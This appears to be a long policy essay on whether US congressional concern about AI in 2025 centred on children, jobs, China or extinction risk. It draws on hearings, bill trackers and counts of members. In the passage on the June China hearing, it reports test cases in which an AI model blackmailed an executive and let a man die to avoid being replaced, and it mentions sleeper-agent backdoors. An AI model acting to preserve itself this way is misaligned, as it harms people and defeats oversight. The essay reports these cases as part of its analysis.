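# Did Congress's concern about AI in 2025 rest on children, jobs and Big Tech, or on extinction?

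## Congress, AI and the two readings of 2025

The 119th United States Congress opened in January 2025 and runs until January 2027. In its first year, members held hearings on artificial intelligence (AI), wrote bills about it and voted on whether states could keep regulating it, while President Donald Trump's White House pressed for fewer rules. Commentators disagree about what worried those members. Some point to chatbots that harmed children, lost jobs and resentment of large technology companies. Others think members had come to fear that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity (the extinction argument). The answer bears on whether people campaigning against that danger should work with those who care mainly about children, jobs and the power of technology companies.

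### Who held power, and how a bill becomes law

Republicans held the presidency and narrow majorities in both chambers of Congress. In August 2025 the House had 219 Republicans, 212 Democrats and four empty seats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025). The Senate had 53 Republicans, 45 Democrats and two independents who sat with the Democrats.

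The White House changed course on AI as soon as Trump returned to office. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, describes the change in *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). Trump repealed President Joe Biden's executive order on AI and signed a new one on American "dominance" in the technology. Vice President JD Vance warned in February that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The administration also turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which puts more emphasis on promoting AI.

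The White House also wanted preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. In December Trump tried again without Congress, issuing an executive order that told federal agencies to look for and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

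Introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the steps. A new bill goes to the committee that handles its subject, and the committee's chair, who always comes from the majority party, decides which bills get attention. Those bills may get a hearing, where members question outside witnesses. The committee then holds a meeting called a markup, where it amends the text and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. After that, the bill needs time on the floor, and in the House the majority's leaders largely control the schedule. In the Senate a minority can prolong debate, and ending it usually takes 60 votes, so the 53 Republicans of 2025 needed at least seven senators from the other side for an ordinary bill. Both chambers must pass identical text. The President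 can veto it, and Congress rarely overrides a veto, so sponsors have to consider the President's views from the start. Bills that have not become law when the two-year Congress ends expire.

Between 3 January and 30 November 2025, members introduced 9,581 bills and 230 joint resolutions (which can also become law), according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2025). By the end of that period, 39 of them, about one in 250, had become law. Committees had reported 610 of the 11,330 measures of every kind introduced, and Trump had vetoed nothing. Most bills therefore died because a committee never took them up.

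Not all the measures that became law were major. The National Archives' *119th Congress* list gives 72 public laws for the first session, a few of them dated January 2026. Of these, 22 cancel a federal agency's rule and one names a post office. The Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) shows a similar pattern in the second session, with 6,128 new measures and 34 public laws from January through August 2026.

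AI bills had to go through the same process as other bills. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025 a House subcommittee approved 18 bills on harms to children online, some of which dealt with chatbots. But a subcommittee cannot send bills to the floor, so all 18 still had to go before the full committee, the House, the Senate and the President. Sponsors facing those steps often try to attach their text to a bill that leaders already plan to pass. The moratorium got into the budget bill this way. That bill moved under reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate act by simple majority.

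The absence of a law on some danger is therefore poor evidence that members were indifferent to it. A bill is not strong evidence that they cared, either, since a member can introduce one with little effort and without expecting it to advance.

### The grievances and the two readings

Four complaints about AI come up again and again in the record of 2025.

- Chatbots and minors: in September Matthew and Maria Raine testified to Congress about their son Adam, who killed himself at 16 after, his father said, a chatbot had encouraged him.
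- Jobs: members of both parties feared that AI would displace workers, and in December a Republican senator, Jim Banks, and a Democratic one, Lisa Blunt Rochester, each introduced a bill to prepare the workforce.
- Power bills and Big Tech: the electricity that data centres consume gave politicians a way to connect AI with household costs and with an older anger at rich technology companies.
- Extinction: some researchers, campaigners and members warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI, which would match humans across most cognitive tasks) or superintelligence (which would far exceed them) could act against its operators' intentions in a way nobody could stop.

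The concerns about children and jobs are about near-term harms, which people have already reported or expect soon. The concern about Big Tech is populist, meaning that it sets ordinary people against the companies and their owners, and it has a left and a right wing. The 2026 Straight Arrow News article *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* pairs Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Both want federal regulation of AI, but Casar wants Congress to pass laws limiting corporate power, while Bannon wants the President to use his own power against the industry.

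The first reading of 2025 holds that near-term harms and populism explain nearly everything. The political reporter David Weigel made this case for Semafor that November in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Weigel (2025) writes that going after chatbots felt to Democrats like going after "Big Tobacco" in the 1990s, and that accusing Republicans of favours to technology companies was second nature to them. On the right, some of Trump's own allies worried about jobs, loneliness and the power of the states. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, explained the near-unanimous vote against the moratorium by saying that people wanted protection from abuse and that the AI industry controlled the White House. Much of this reading's appeal is that it doesn't assume anyone changed their mind about what machines can do, because each grievance fits a fight that members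 already knew how to have. It also helps explain why David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said of the December order that the administration would leave state child-safety laws alone, apparently because it expected to lose that fight.

The second reading accepts all this but adds that the extinction argument gained real ground. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer in June 2025, was an early and enthusiastic statement of this view. It followed a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent superintelligent actor that the whole world would have to contend with. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said that anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention. The article called such remarks "unthinkable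 just months ago" and said the interest looked more durable than a similar burst in spring 2023, though it acknowledged that this might be wishful thinking. Observers later counted the members who take AGI seriously. On this reading, the moratorium's defeat and the chatbot hearings are the visible part of a larger change, in which members who first became concerned about AI for one reason began to listen to warnings about the others.

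Campaigners did not always keep the two kinds of concern apart. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that urges caution, was interviewed for Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* and spoke of "two big buckets" of concern, one for acute harms and one for existential threats. Some of what Woolf found on the right fits neither bucket well. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind blasphemous, an objection that would apply even if superintelligence were safe.

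### The rival: competition with China

Congress may have been most concerned in 2025 about the AI race with China, which would make both readings wrong about its main priority. In mid-2025, Thierer called that race "the dominant congressional concern". He compares two Senate hearings. At the Judiciary Committee's hearing in May 2023, senators and witnesses discussed rules for AI, including licensing, audits and new federal regulators. The Commerce Committee called its May 2025 hearing "Winning the AI Race", and its chair, Ted Cruz, wanted to remove restraints on the industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged senators to regulate AI at the first hearing but told them at the second that a requirement for prior government approval would be "disastrous".

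The comparison is striking but rather convenient, because the committees are different and a chair who picks the subject and the witnesses can make a hearing sound like almost anything. Thierer also wrote before the Senate took the moratorium out of the budget bill and before the Raines testified. The R Street Institute wants light regulation, which talk of a race tends to support. None of this makes Thierer wrong about the mood that spring. Trump's December order rested on the same argument about China, and Josh Vlasto, the spokesman for the industry's campaign fund, answered Weigel's questions about populist anger by asking whether people would rather have the United States or China in charge of the technology. Even Transformer conceded that the June hearing was mostly about beating China.

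A harder problem is that members mixed the themes. At that hearing Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, played a clip from the film *The Matrix*. In the official transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), he describes the last of humankind at war with "a rogue AI army" that has broken loose from human control. He then explained what AGI is and immediately said that China was making an all-out push to dominate it and would use it to surveil and suppress Americans. His remarks plainly count as both extinction talk and China talk.

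The China hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, Congress's real worry was rivalry with China, which discouraged it from regulating American companies. In the weak version, members expressed their other worries in terms of China because that was the accepted way to discuss serious matters in Washington. Only the strong version is an alternative to the two readings.

### What "concern" could mean

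Whether congressional concern about AI centered on children or on extinction can depend on whether one looks at what members talked about, what motivated them, what they legislated on, or what won votes in Congress and at elections. A member may be deeply worried about losing control of AI but talk in public about children, because constituents understand that concern. Another may give a speech on superintelligence but put all their effort into a chatbot bill.

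Motive is by far the hardest of the four to establish, because a transcript can't show it directly. The best indirect evidence is what had just happened when a member took up the issue, and whether the member stuck to a position that annoyed donors, party leaders or the White House. The table shows what we would expect to find if each explanation were right, using the strong version of the China explanation.

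| | Near-term harms and populism | Extinction argument | Competition with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members talked about | Mostly children, jobs and Big Tech; extinction rare and left to a few members | Loss of control or extinction raised by many members, in both parties and several committees | Mostly the race; other harms mentioned as the price of losing it |
| What moved them | Members act after parents' testimony, layoffs or complaints about power bills | Members act after warnings about superintelligence, and accept a political cost | Members drop safeguards when told that these help China |
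| What they legislated on | Chatbots, age checks, workforce measures, liability | Testing, licensing or halting the most advanced systems | Export controls, bans on Chinese AI, military AI, preemption |
| What won votes | Child-safety measures pass easily; candidates gain by attacking AI companies | A measure against loss of control passes on its own merits; some voters choose on the issue | Pro-industry measures pass; candidates gain by promising to win the race |

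### Bundling, dilution and salience

Suppose a senator introduces a bill with two parts, Title I and Title II. Title I bars companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18. Title II requires developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models to test, before release, whether the models could help someone build a weapon or evade their operators' control. Parents' groups campaign for the bill, as do groups concerned about catastrophic risk, meaning mass-scale harms such as extinction, loss of control and AI-aided weapons. The sponsor has 54 votes and needs 60. Six more senators agree to vote for the bill if the sponsor removes Title II, and the sponsor does. The President signs the chatbot law, and newspapers report that Congress has acted on AI.

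Bundling means presenting catastrophic risk together with other complaints about AI, whether in one bill, one message or one coalition. Dilution is what efforts to address catastrophic risk may lose as a result. In the invented case, they could lose attention, if members now think they have dealt with AI, or precision, if the only rules on the books concern chatbots. They could also lose bargaining power, since Title II's backers have used up their favours on a law that serves other people's aims. Whether the backers are worse off depends on what would have happened without bundling. If Title II alone would never have got a hearing, they have lost little and gained some allies. If the industry would have accepted Title II in return for preemption, they have lost a statute they could otherwise have had.

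Salience probably explains part of why the six senators kept Title I. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people care about, as distinct from what they think of it. A voter can agree with a pollster that AI might end humanity and then choose a candidate based on grocery prices. Lau and colleagues mention a Searchlight Institute survey in which 67 percent worried that the government was doing too little about AI's harms, while 12 percent feared it would do too much. Those figures measure opinion. The same people's biggest worries were job displacement, privacy and misinformation. That ranking comes closer to measuring salience, but it covers only worries about AI, so it doesn't show how much AI matters to people compared with rent or health care.

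People who favour bundling the issues hope that concern about the prominent ones will help the others. Transformer's article *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* expresses this hope in its title. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, adds that laws which start with children can widen later, and gives Britain's Online Safety Act as an example. But Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that while he was glad of the attention to children, he feared a patchwork of laws, each aimed at a different risk. Thierer expects a bill that covers copyright, child safety, elections and everything else to fail because it tries to do too much.

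Anton Leicht, who writes on AI politics, is more worried about the coalition against the moratorium than about the bill itself. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht argues that everyone with a complaint about AI could unite against the moratorium because none of them wanted broad preemption with nothing in return, but that momentum behind mainstream complaints about technology does not make a law on frontier AI more likely. In *the flood*, Leicht adds that most of the coalition, from child-safety groups to unions, would never agree to give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on AI safety.

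## What members of Congress said about AI

Few members of Congress have publicly suggested that they expect machines to match or surpass people. An independent writer made the broadest attempt to count those who have, and spent a few hundred dollars using AI models to research members' views. Anthropic's Claude searched the web for every member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they feared for humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views. The instructions for scoring fear for humanity specified a danger to everyone, not just to the United States, so alarm about Chinese AI would not count. The China scale ran from 0, for a member who never mentioned China, to 100, for one who gave no other reason for caring about AI.

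Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Most of the others were thinking of China when they discussed AI, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to discuss it only in terms of China. Taking AGI seriously did not correlate with party, although most of the members who scored highest on fear for humanity were Democrats. The writer estimated that roughly 20 members take AGI seriously and published a list of 21, with a quotation and a short verdict on each. The tally below groups them by verdict.

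| | Members | Number | Share of 535 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice a concern about safety | Democrats: Beyer, Blumenthal, Foster, Krishnamoorthi, Lieu, Murphy, Sherman, Tokuda, Wasserman Schultz. Republicans: Crenshaw, Hawley, Moran, Rounds. Independent: Sanders | 14 | 2.6% |
| Speak only or mostly of the race with China | Republicans: Burlison, Crawford, Guthrie, Mace, Ricketts, Westerman. Democrat: Slotkin | 7 | 1.3% |

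Some of the fourteen made the extinction argument outright. Bill Foster, a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, compared the development of AI to evolution and pointed out that many living things survive by deceiving others. Brad Sherman cited the fate of the Neanderthals after a more intelligent species appeared. Don Beyer, who is studying for a master's degree in machine learning at 75, argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity would be too large to ignore. The evidence for including others is weaker. Chris Murphy worried mostly about jobs and the spiritual effects of AI, and Mike Rounds about people using it to create pandemics. Dan Crenshaw is on the list because of a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known proponent of the extinction argument.

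The writer checked the published quotations but only spot-checked the scores, and called them noisy. The quotations come from several years, so the list cannot show that anyone changed their mind in 2025. It also misplaces some members. It shows Nancy Mace as concerned only with losing to China, yet at a hearing in September 2025 she asked what people should fear most once AI starts building its own successors. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present a statement almost identical to Mace's opening remarks that day as a sign that politicians are taking notice, on the page *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* of the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The list also omits several members who raised such dangers at a June hearing. But even if the true number were double the list's count, it would be about one member in twenty.

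Measuring support as a share of Congress's 535 members counts every member equally, which understates the China group's advantage. In 2025, three of its seven members chaired full House committees: Brett Guthrie (Energy and Commerce, which handles many technology bills), Rick Crawford (Intelligence) and Bruce Westerman (Natural Resources). None of the fourteen chaired a full committee, although Josh Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee and made use of that position.

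### The June hearing on China

Talk of superintelligence unexpectedly found its most receptive congressional audience of the year in the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair, opened the 25 June session by calling AI the central technology of a new Cold War (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, official transcript, 2025). Two of the three witnesses then told members that winning that contest would not be enough.

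Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network, said the United States was in two races. One was with China for commercial and military advantage. The other was a race towards superintelligence, which Beall described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system whoever built it. Beall asked Congress for a classified programme to test whether people could lose control of AI systems or use them as weapons. Beall also wanted narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems looked imminent.

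Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. He described an Anthropic experiment in which Claude acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests, though nobody had yet seen this in real use. The third witness, the defence strategist Thomas Mahnken, was more concerned that Americans would worry too much about what might go wrong.

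Three of the sixteen members who attended, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Neal Dunn and Jill Tokuda, talked about AI systems acting against their operators. Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, got Clark to confirm that in another extreme test a model had let a man die to avoid being replaced. Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether to worry that a computer might turn on its owner and use the owner's banking data. Clark said no, because companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave normally for six months and then change. When Clark replied that researchers can build such "sleeper agents" and that an Anthropic team would need about a month to check a single model for one, Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better.

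Tokuda, citing Beall's testimony, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and then asked about loss of control. The blogger thezvi noted in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that there was no time left for an answer, because Tokuda had first talked about budget cuts at federal agencies and what AI companies owe the public. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about the strategic surprises that could follow once AI systems do their own research and development. Transformer reports that Ro Khanna, a Democrat, brought up outside verification of safety standards, and Seth Moulton, also a Democrat, wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions. Moulton's concern, though, was what China might do, since American companies were already following their own norms.

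Some of the remarks that sounded most like the extinction argument were about winning the race to build AI. Transformer quoted Dusty Johnson's line about urgency as evidence of a new seriousness. In the transcript, Johnson went straight on to say that losing the race could trigger a global crisis and that the country therefore had to win, and then asked about the location of data centres. Johnson later asked two witnesses whether too much attention to safety would slow the United States down. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the century's superpower and set the rules for everyone else. Torres wanted to build it with the urgency of the Manhattan Project.

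Krishnamoorthi also brought children into the debate. Besides the clip from *The Matrix*, Krishnamoorthi's opening statement included a chatbot that had encouraged a teenager who wanted to be rid of his parents, a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, and a stroke patient who could speak again thanks to AI. Later, Krishnamoorthi showed the committee that the Chinese model DeepSeek would write a blog post promoting anorexia, while Claude refused. Harm to children, rogue AI and Chinese power all appeared as parts of one problem.

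Only one of the bills that members promoted at the hearing dealt with AGI safety. Krishnamoorthi was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to follow human values and obey the laws that apply to people, and he said that no country's AI should be released until it was known to be safe. As thezvi remarked, nobody knows how to ensure either of those things. The other bills dealt with China or with the government's own use of AI. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced one that day to stop federal agencies using Chinese and Russian models, and Moolenaar had another to track advanced chips after their sale.

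The blogger thezvi estimated that most of the talk was about democracy defeating authoritarianism, but still thought the serious questions unusual and welcome. The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, called the hearing the most "AGI-serious" discussion Congress had ever held. Others heard a debate about China. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* described members of both parties as adamant that the United States must lead. Moolenaar followed the hearing that same week with a letter, publicised in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *The US Must Win the AI Race*, which repeated the theme of a new Cold War. In 2026 André Carson, a Democrat who had attended, recalled the hearing as proof of how much was at stake in the competition with China. He did not say it had changed how members thought about losing control of AI, though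 one might have expected him to if it had.

### The chatbot hearing and the day after

On 16 September Hawley chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing called "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots". Dick Durbin of Illinois was the senior Democrat. The Raines had sued OpenAI over their son's death. In another lawsuit, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleged that his addiction to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had led to his suicide.

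Mitchell Prinstein (2025) spoke for the American Psychological Association in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*. Prinstein complained that people discuss AI as a matter of computer science, productivity or national security, and urged senators to see it as one of public health and human development. Prinstein testified that over half of American adolescents older than 13 use generative AI and that companies are putting chatbots into toys for children under six.

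Prinstein raised four worries about AI toys. The toys might disturb the bond between a toddler and its parents, since small children may not grasp that the toy isn't a person. They don't teach in the gradual way that works for young children. They can pass on biased or unsuitable material, and it is unclear what happens if a child confides in one about abuse. And hardly anyone is teaching children that AI can be wrong. The testimony's section on implications for society at large deals with unregulated consumer products and the misuse of people's data and likenesses.

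Campaigners had a similar agenda. The day before the hearing, Keesing and Sunderland (2025) of Issue One, a political reform group, published *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, a list of questions they wanted senators to ask. Many were about why safeguards had failed. The Raines' lawyers, for instance, said that Adam had mentioned suicide to ChatGPT 213 times and that the chatbot had mentioned it more than 1,200 times, while OpenAI advertised a tool that could detect self-harm content with up to 99.8 percent accuracy. Other questions covered liability, children's data, research by independent scholars and protection for whistleblowers. None of the questions concerned superintelligence or loss of control.

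Keesing and Sunderland also wrote that there seemed to be "two separate Congresses". One warned that regulation would cripple innovation, and the other, which included members of both parties, pressed for protection of children and consumers. The members who had talked about rogue AI in June do not obviously fit into either group. Hawley responded to the families with the GUARD Act, a bill to keep AI companions away from minors.

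An ordinary hearing the next day suggests what members discussed when the witnesses included neither grieving parents nor a campaigner on superintelligence. A House Oversight subcommittee under Mace met for 78 minutes to discuss the future of AI. The House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) lists three witnesses: Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association, an industry body; Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank; and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution. Six members took part and spent most of their time on jobs, China, computer chips and electricity. Nobody mentioned companion chatbots or the families who had testified in the Senate.

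Members of both parties worried about jobs. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, spent two full turns and the closing remarks on them. At a recent job fair in the district, Subramanyam had expected to meet laid-off federal workers and found even more computing graduates who couldn't get hired. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, recalled politicians telling coal miners to learn to code and wondered what those miners were thinking now. Shontel Brown, the senior Democrat, feared that automation would hurt Black workers most. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was less worried and compared AI to the tractor, which had let a few farmers do the work of many. None of them had much of a plan, and Subramanyam admitted to having no answers yet.

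AGI came up anyway, partly because Hammond's opening statement was almost entirely about it. Mace asked how soon AI would create its own successors and what the biggest concern would be. Hammond said "that we lose control in some manner", either over the systems themselves or over the spread of dangerous abilities. Mace took this to mean hacking, and talked about power grids and medical records. Burlison, who called AI "one of my favorite topics", read out a passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines and so be the last invention people need to make. Burlison left out Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later, Burlison asked how anyone could give AI values when humans cannot agree on the meaning of free speech. Hammond called the problem unsolved. Burlison then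 turned to data privacy and the calls he gets every day from strangers who want to buy his rental homes.

These exchanges suggest that Mace and Burlison care about more than China, the only concern attributed to them in the list of 21. They don't show that either member accepted the extinction argument. Both were curious about self-improving AI, but when a witness told them that controlling it was an unsolved problem, they went back to a danger they already knew. Turner Lee gave them some reason to do so when she told the subcommittee that she was sceptical of AGI and of existential threats for the foreseeable future.

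### Earlier hearings and other parliaments

Judging whether the extinction argument gained ground in 2025 requires a comparison with earlier years, and Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) provides part of it. Leach read about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 and grouped what people said into themes. Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead because they carry American values. Senators took up these ideas.

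Leach gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one passage and 16 in another. Ten came from the technology industry, which is either about half or five-eighths of them. The paper is openly hostile to what Leach regards as industry hype, and Leach was looking for ideas that help the industry, so we can't use it to measure how often senators brought up extinction.

Worry about China and alarm about superhuman AI both seemed new in Congress in 2025, but senators had voiced them earlier. Senator Chris Coons feared in 2023 that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, so Thierer's contrast between a Senate that discussed licensing in 2023 and one that discussed racing China in 2025 seems too simple. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired six hearings on AI, thought in 2023 that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he compared AI to a gold rush and did not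 believe that anyone would pause it. At the last hearing, in September 2024, he warned that a machine as intelligent as a person could deceive and manipulate people and have "a mind of its own" in war. Yudkowsky and Soares's website reproduces that passage.

So Transformer exaggerated in June 2025 when it said such awareness would have been unthinkable just months earlier. The argument was not new, though some of the members making it may have been new to the subject. Leach's hearings took place in a technology subcommittee whose chair specialised in AI. In June 2025 the concern came from Democrats and from Republicans such as Dunn and Moran, on a committee that existed to confront China. But one hearing with well-chosen witnesses is weak evidence of a trend.

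A much larger study gives reason to doubt that Congress was preoccupied with near-term harms either, at least on the House floor. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments, including the US House, between January 2023 and April 2026. Chueri and Törnberg searched the speeches for mentions of AI and automation, then used a language model to pick out those that dealt with work and to record whether each speaker saw a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done. The model agreed with a human coder on which speeches were relevant in 97.8 percent of 538 test cases, a far more thorough check than the list of 21 received.

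AI was a minor subject in all 33 countries. The share of speeches that mentioned it rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026, and the share of those speeches that concerned work rose from 18 to about 34 percent. Most speakers wanted more AI. Investment and help with adoption made up 55 percent of the responses they proposed, regulation or restriction 22 percent, training 21 percent, and compensation for people who lose out 2 percent. Speakers in the United States were among those who leaned most strongly towards seeing AI as an opportunity for work.

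This does not settle which reading is right. Chueri and Törnberg studied only what legislators said about AI and work, so a speech on extinction or a child's suicide would appear in their results only if it also touched on jobs. They left out the Senate and all committee hearings, including every American hearing described here. Their figures also cover more than three years and two presidents. Still, members speaking to the whole House tended to talk about AI as good for work, which is some evidence against the view that fear of unemployment drove Congress in 2025. Subramanyam and Crane may have been exceptions, or members may voice their doubts only in committee.

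### What members said moved them

Hawley's motives matter most here, because the list of 21 includes him among those worried about safety and because he ran the chatbot hearing. In an interview for Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*, he said his belief that Congress must regulate AI had hardened after he talked with parents whose children had come to harm after using chatbots. The conversations affected him as a father of young children. Seeing the chats themselves "just convinced me, to my core", he said.

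The rest of the interview was about politics. Hawley said that Republicans should stand with working people and children, and that voters who already find their bills too high will resent a Silicon Valley company that raises electricity prices. Axios describes this as a bet that such issues can turn the party against Big Tech, and mentions that Hawley may run for president in 2028. By Hawley's own account, the first reading is right, because parents came first, followed by power bills and workers, and extinction did not come up.

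That account may be incomplete. A politician trying to win over other Republicans will naturally choose the reasons most likely to persuade them, and Hawley had also attacked AI on other grounds. In a speech to a conservative conference that September, he declared that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their natural limits, and some of them welcome the prospect of merging with machines or giving way to them. Hawley objects that this would degrade human beings, which is close to what Joe Allen told Woolf about blasphemy. Someone could hold that view even if they expected superintelligence to be perfectly obedient. Hawley also complained in the interview about chatbots that challenge people's religious beliefs.

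The list of 21 cites the line about transhumanism as evidence that Hawley worries about safety, which is a loose use of the word. But Hawley also joined Blumenthal in sponsoring the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill on testing the most advanced systems, so his interest went beyond children and culture. Perhaps the parents made Hawley distrust the companies, and that distrust made the companies' talk of superintelligence sound more alarming to him. The second reading would predict this, and it fits the order of events reasonably well. It is still a guess about one senator, and he had been fighting technology companies for years before ChatGPT was released.

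Hawley opposed Cruz's attempts to block state AI laws and broke with a White House that wanted rapid development. That makes Hawley's commitment to regulating AI more believable, but it doesn't show which danger motivated it, since a senator worried only about children would have had the same reason to defend state laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene invoked the killer computer Skynet when opposing the moratorium, but also cited states' rights in the same sentence.

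Campaigners against extinction risk sometimes say that members of Congress are more frightened in private than they will admit in public. That may be true, since talk of machines killing everyone can sound ridiculous and a member gains little by being the first to raise it, but such reports are weak evidence. The campaigners usually can't name the member, so nobody can check. They tend to meet members who are already willing to listen, and a busy politician may agree with a visitor out of courtesy. Campaigners also have an interest in showing that their meetings work, to donors and to members who might be waiting for others to speak up. An industry lobbyist could leave the same offices with the opposite impression. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who have good reason to show that officials share their fears, rely on public statements on their website.

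Members of Congress occasionally mention private conversations about AI in public. In the summer of 2025, Bernie Sanders said that very knowledgeable people worried that humans would not be able to control AI, and that he had talked to one of them that day. At the June hearing, Krishnamoorthi recalled Clark telling members in an earlier meeting that he had given Claude a year of diary entries and asked what they left out. Both cases show experts introducing ideas to members, but they are weaker evidence of how many members had such meetings and were not persuaded.

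Events a year later gave better evidence that warnings of extinction can influence members. In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity before long, and *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported that growing numbers of members called for new rules. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency".

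## What members wrote into bills and reports

Writing a bill takes more work than giving a speech, because the sponsor has to define terms and spell out who must do what. We can see which dangers members wanted to legislate on by sorting the 85 rows of Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2025), a law firm's list of AI measures before Congress that December.

Each row is assigned to one group, based on the main aim in its title and Steptoe's short description. A measure counts under minors and deepfakes if it would protect people under 18 or restrict AI imitations of real people. It counts under jobs if it would measure AI's effect on employment or prepare the workforce for it, and under national security if it concerns foreign rivals, defence, intelligence, terrorism or technology exports. It counts under catastrophic risk only if the description mentions loss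 of control, extinction or mass-casualty weapons.

| Group | Rows | Share of 85 | Progress beyond introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors and deepfakes | 14 | 16% | 1 became law |
| National security | 14 | 16% | 1 passed the House |
| Jobs | 4 | 5% | None |
| Catastrophic risk | 1 | 1% | None |
| Everything else | 52 | 61% | 1 passed the House, 1 passed the Senate, 5 cleared a committee |

Seven measures on the list concern minors and seven concern deepfakes, together as many as concern national security. But most of the list fits none of the explanations for Congress's concern. It includes bills on Medicare, copyright, tax fraud, sports betting and help for small firms, and six on forecasting weather and wildfires. Members often treated AI as an ordinary tool that some agency should use or monitor.

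A looser counting rule would change the totals more than the ranking. Including three bills to teach AI skills to particular groups, such as medical students, would raise the jobs total to seven. Catastrophic risk would rise to three with the addition of a bill to protect whistleblowers who report AI security flaws and another to fund prizes for interpretability research, which studies why models behave as they do. Three measures also appear twice because Steptoe lists their House and Senate versions separately.

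A bigger problem is that the number of bills is a weak measure of concern. Fourteen bills on a subject may mean only that 14 offices thought a bill on it would look good. The count gives a request for a study of liquid cooling in data centres the same weight as a bill that could keep a frontier model off the market. The tracker also misses clauses inside larger bills, such as the one on a Pentagon AGI committee in that year's defence bill.

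A bill can also serve several aims, and one member can pursue all of them. Steptoe credits Josh Hawley with five bills, one in each group under the rule: a ban on developing AI in China, age checks for chatbots, reports on layoffs, tests for loss of control, and a liability bill. The liability bill falls under "everything else", although its sponsors wrote it with teenagers' deaths in mind. We can't tell from the count which of the five mattered most to Hawley, so we have to read the texts.

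### Bills about children

Hawley introduced the *GUARD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 28 October, six weeks after the chatbot hearing. It would cover anyone who makes a general-purpose chatbot available to people in the United States. Every user would need an account. On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze all existing accounts until users proved their age with government identification or some other reliable method, and typing in a date of birth would not be enough.

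The central ban would stop companies from letting anyone under 18 use "AI companions", which the sponsors define as chatbots that give human-like responses and are designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. It is unclear whether the ban would have covered ChatGPT, the chatbot in the Raines' case, because OpenAI could argue that it had designed a general assistant. Other parts of the bill apply to every chatbot. Each would have to tell users that it is not human, at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes afterwards, and none could pose as a doctor, lawyer or therapist.

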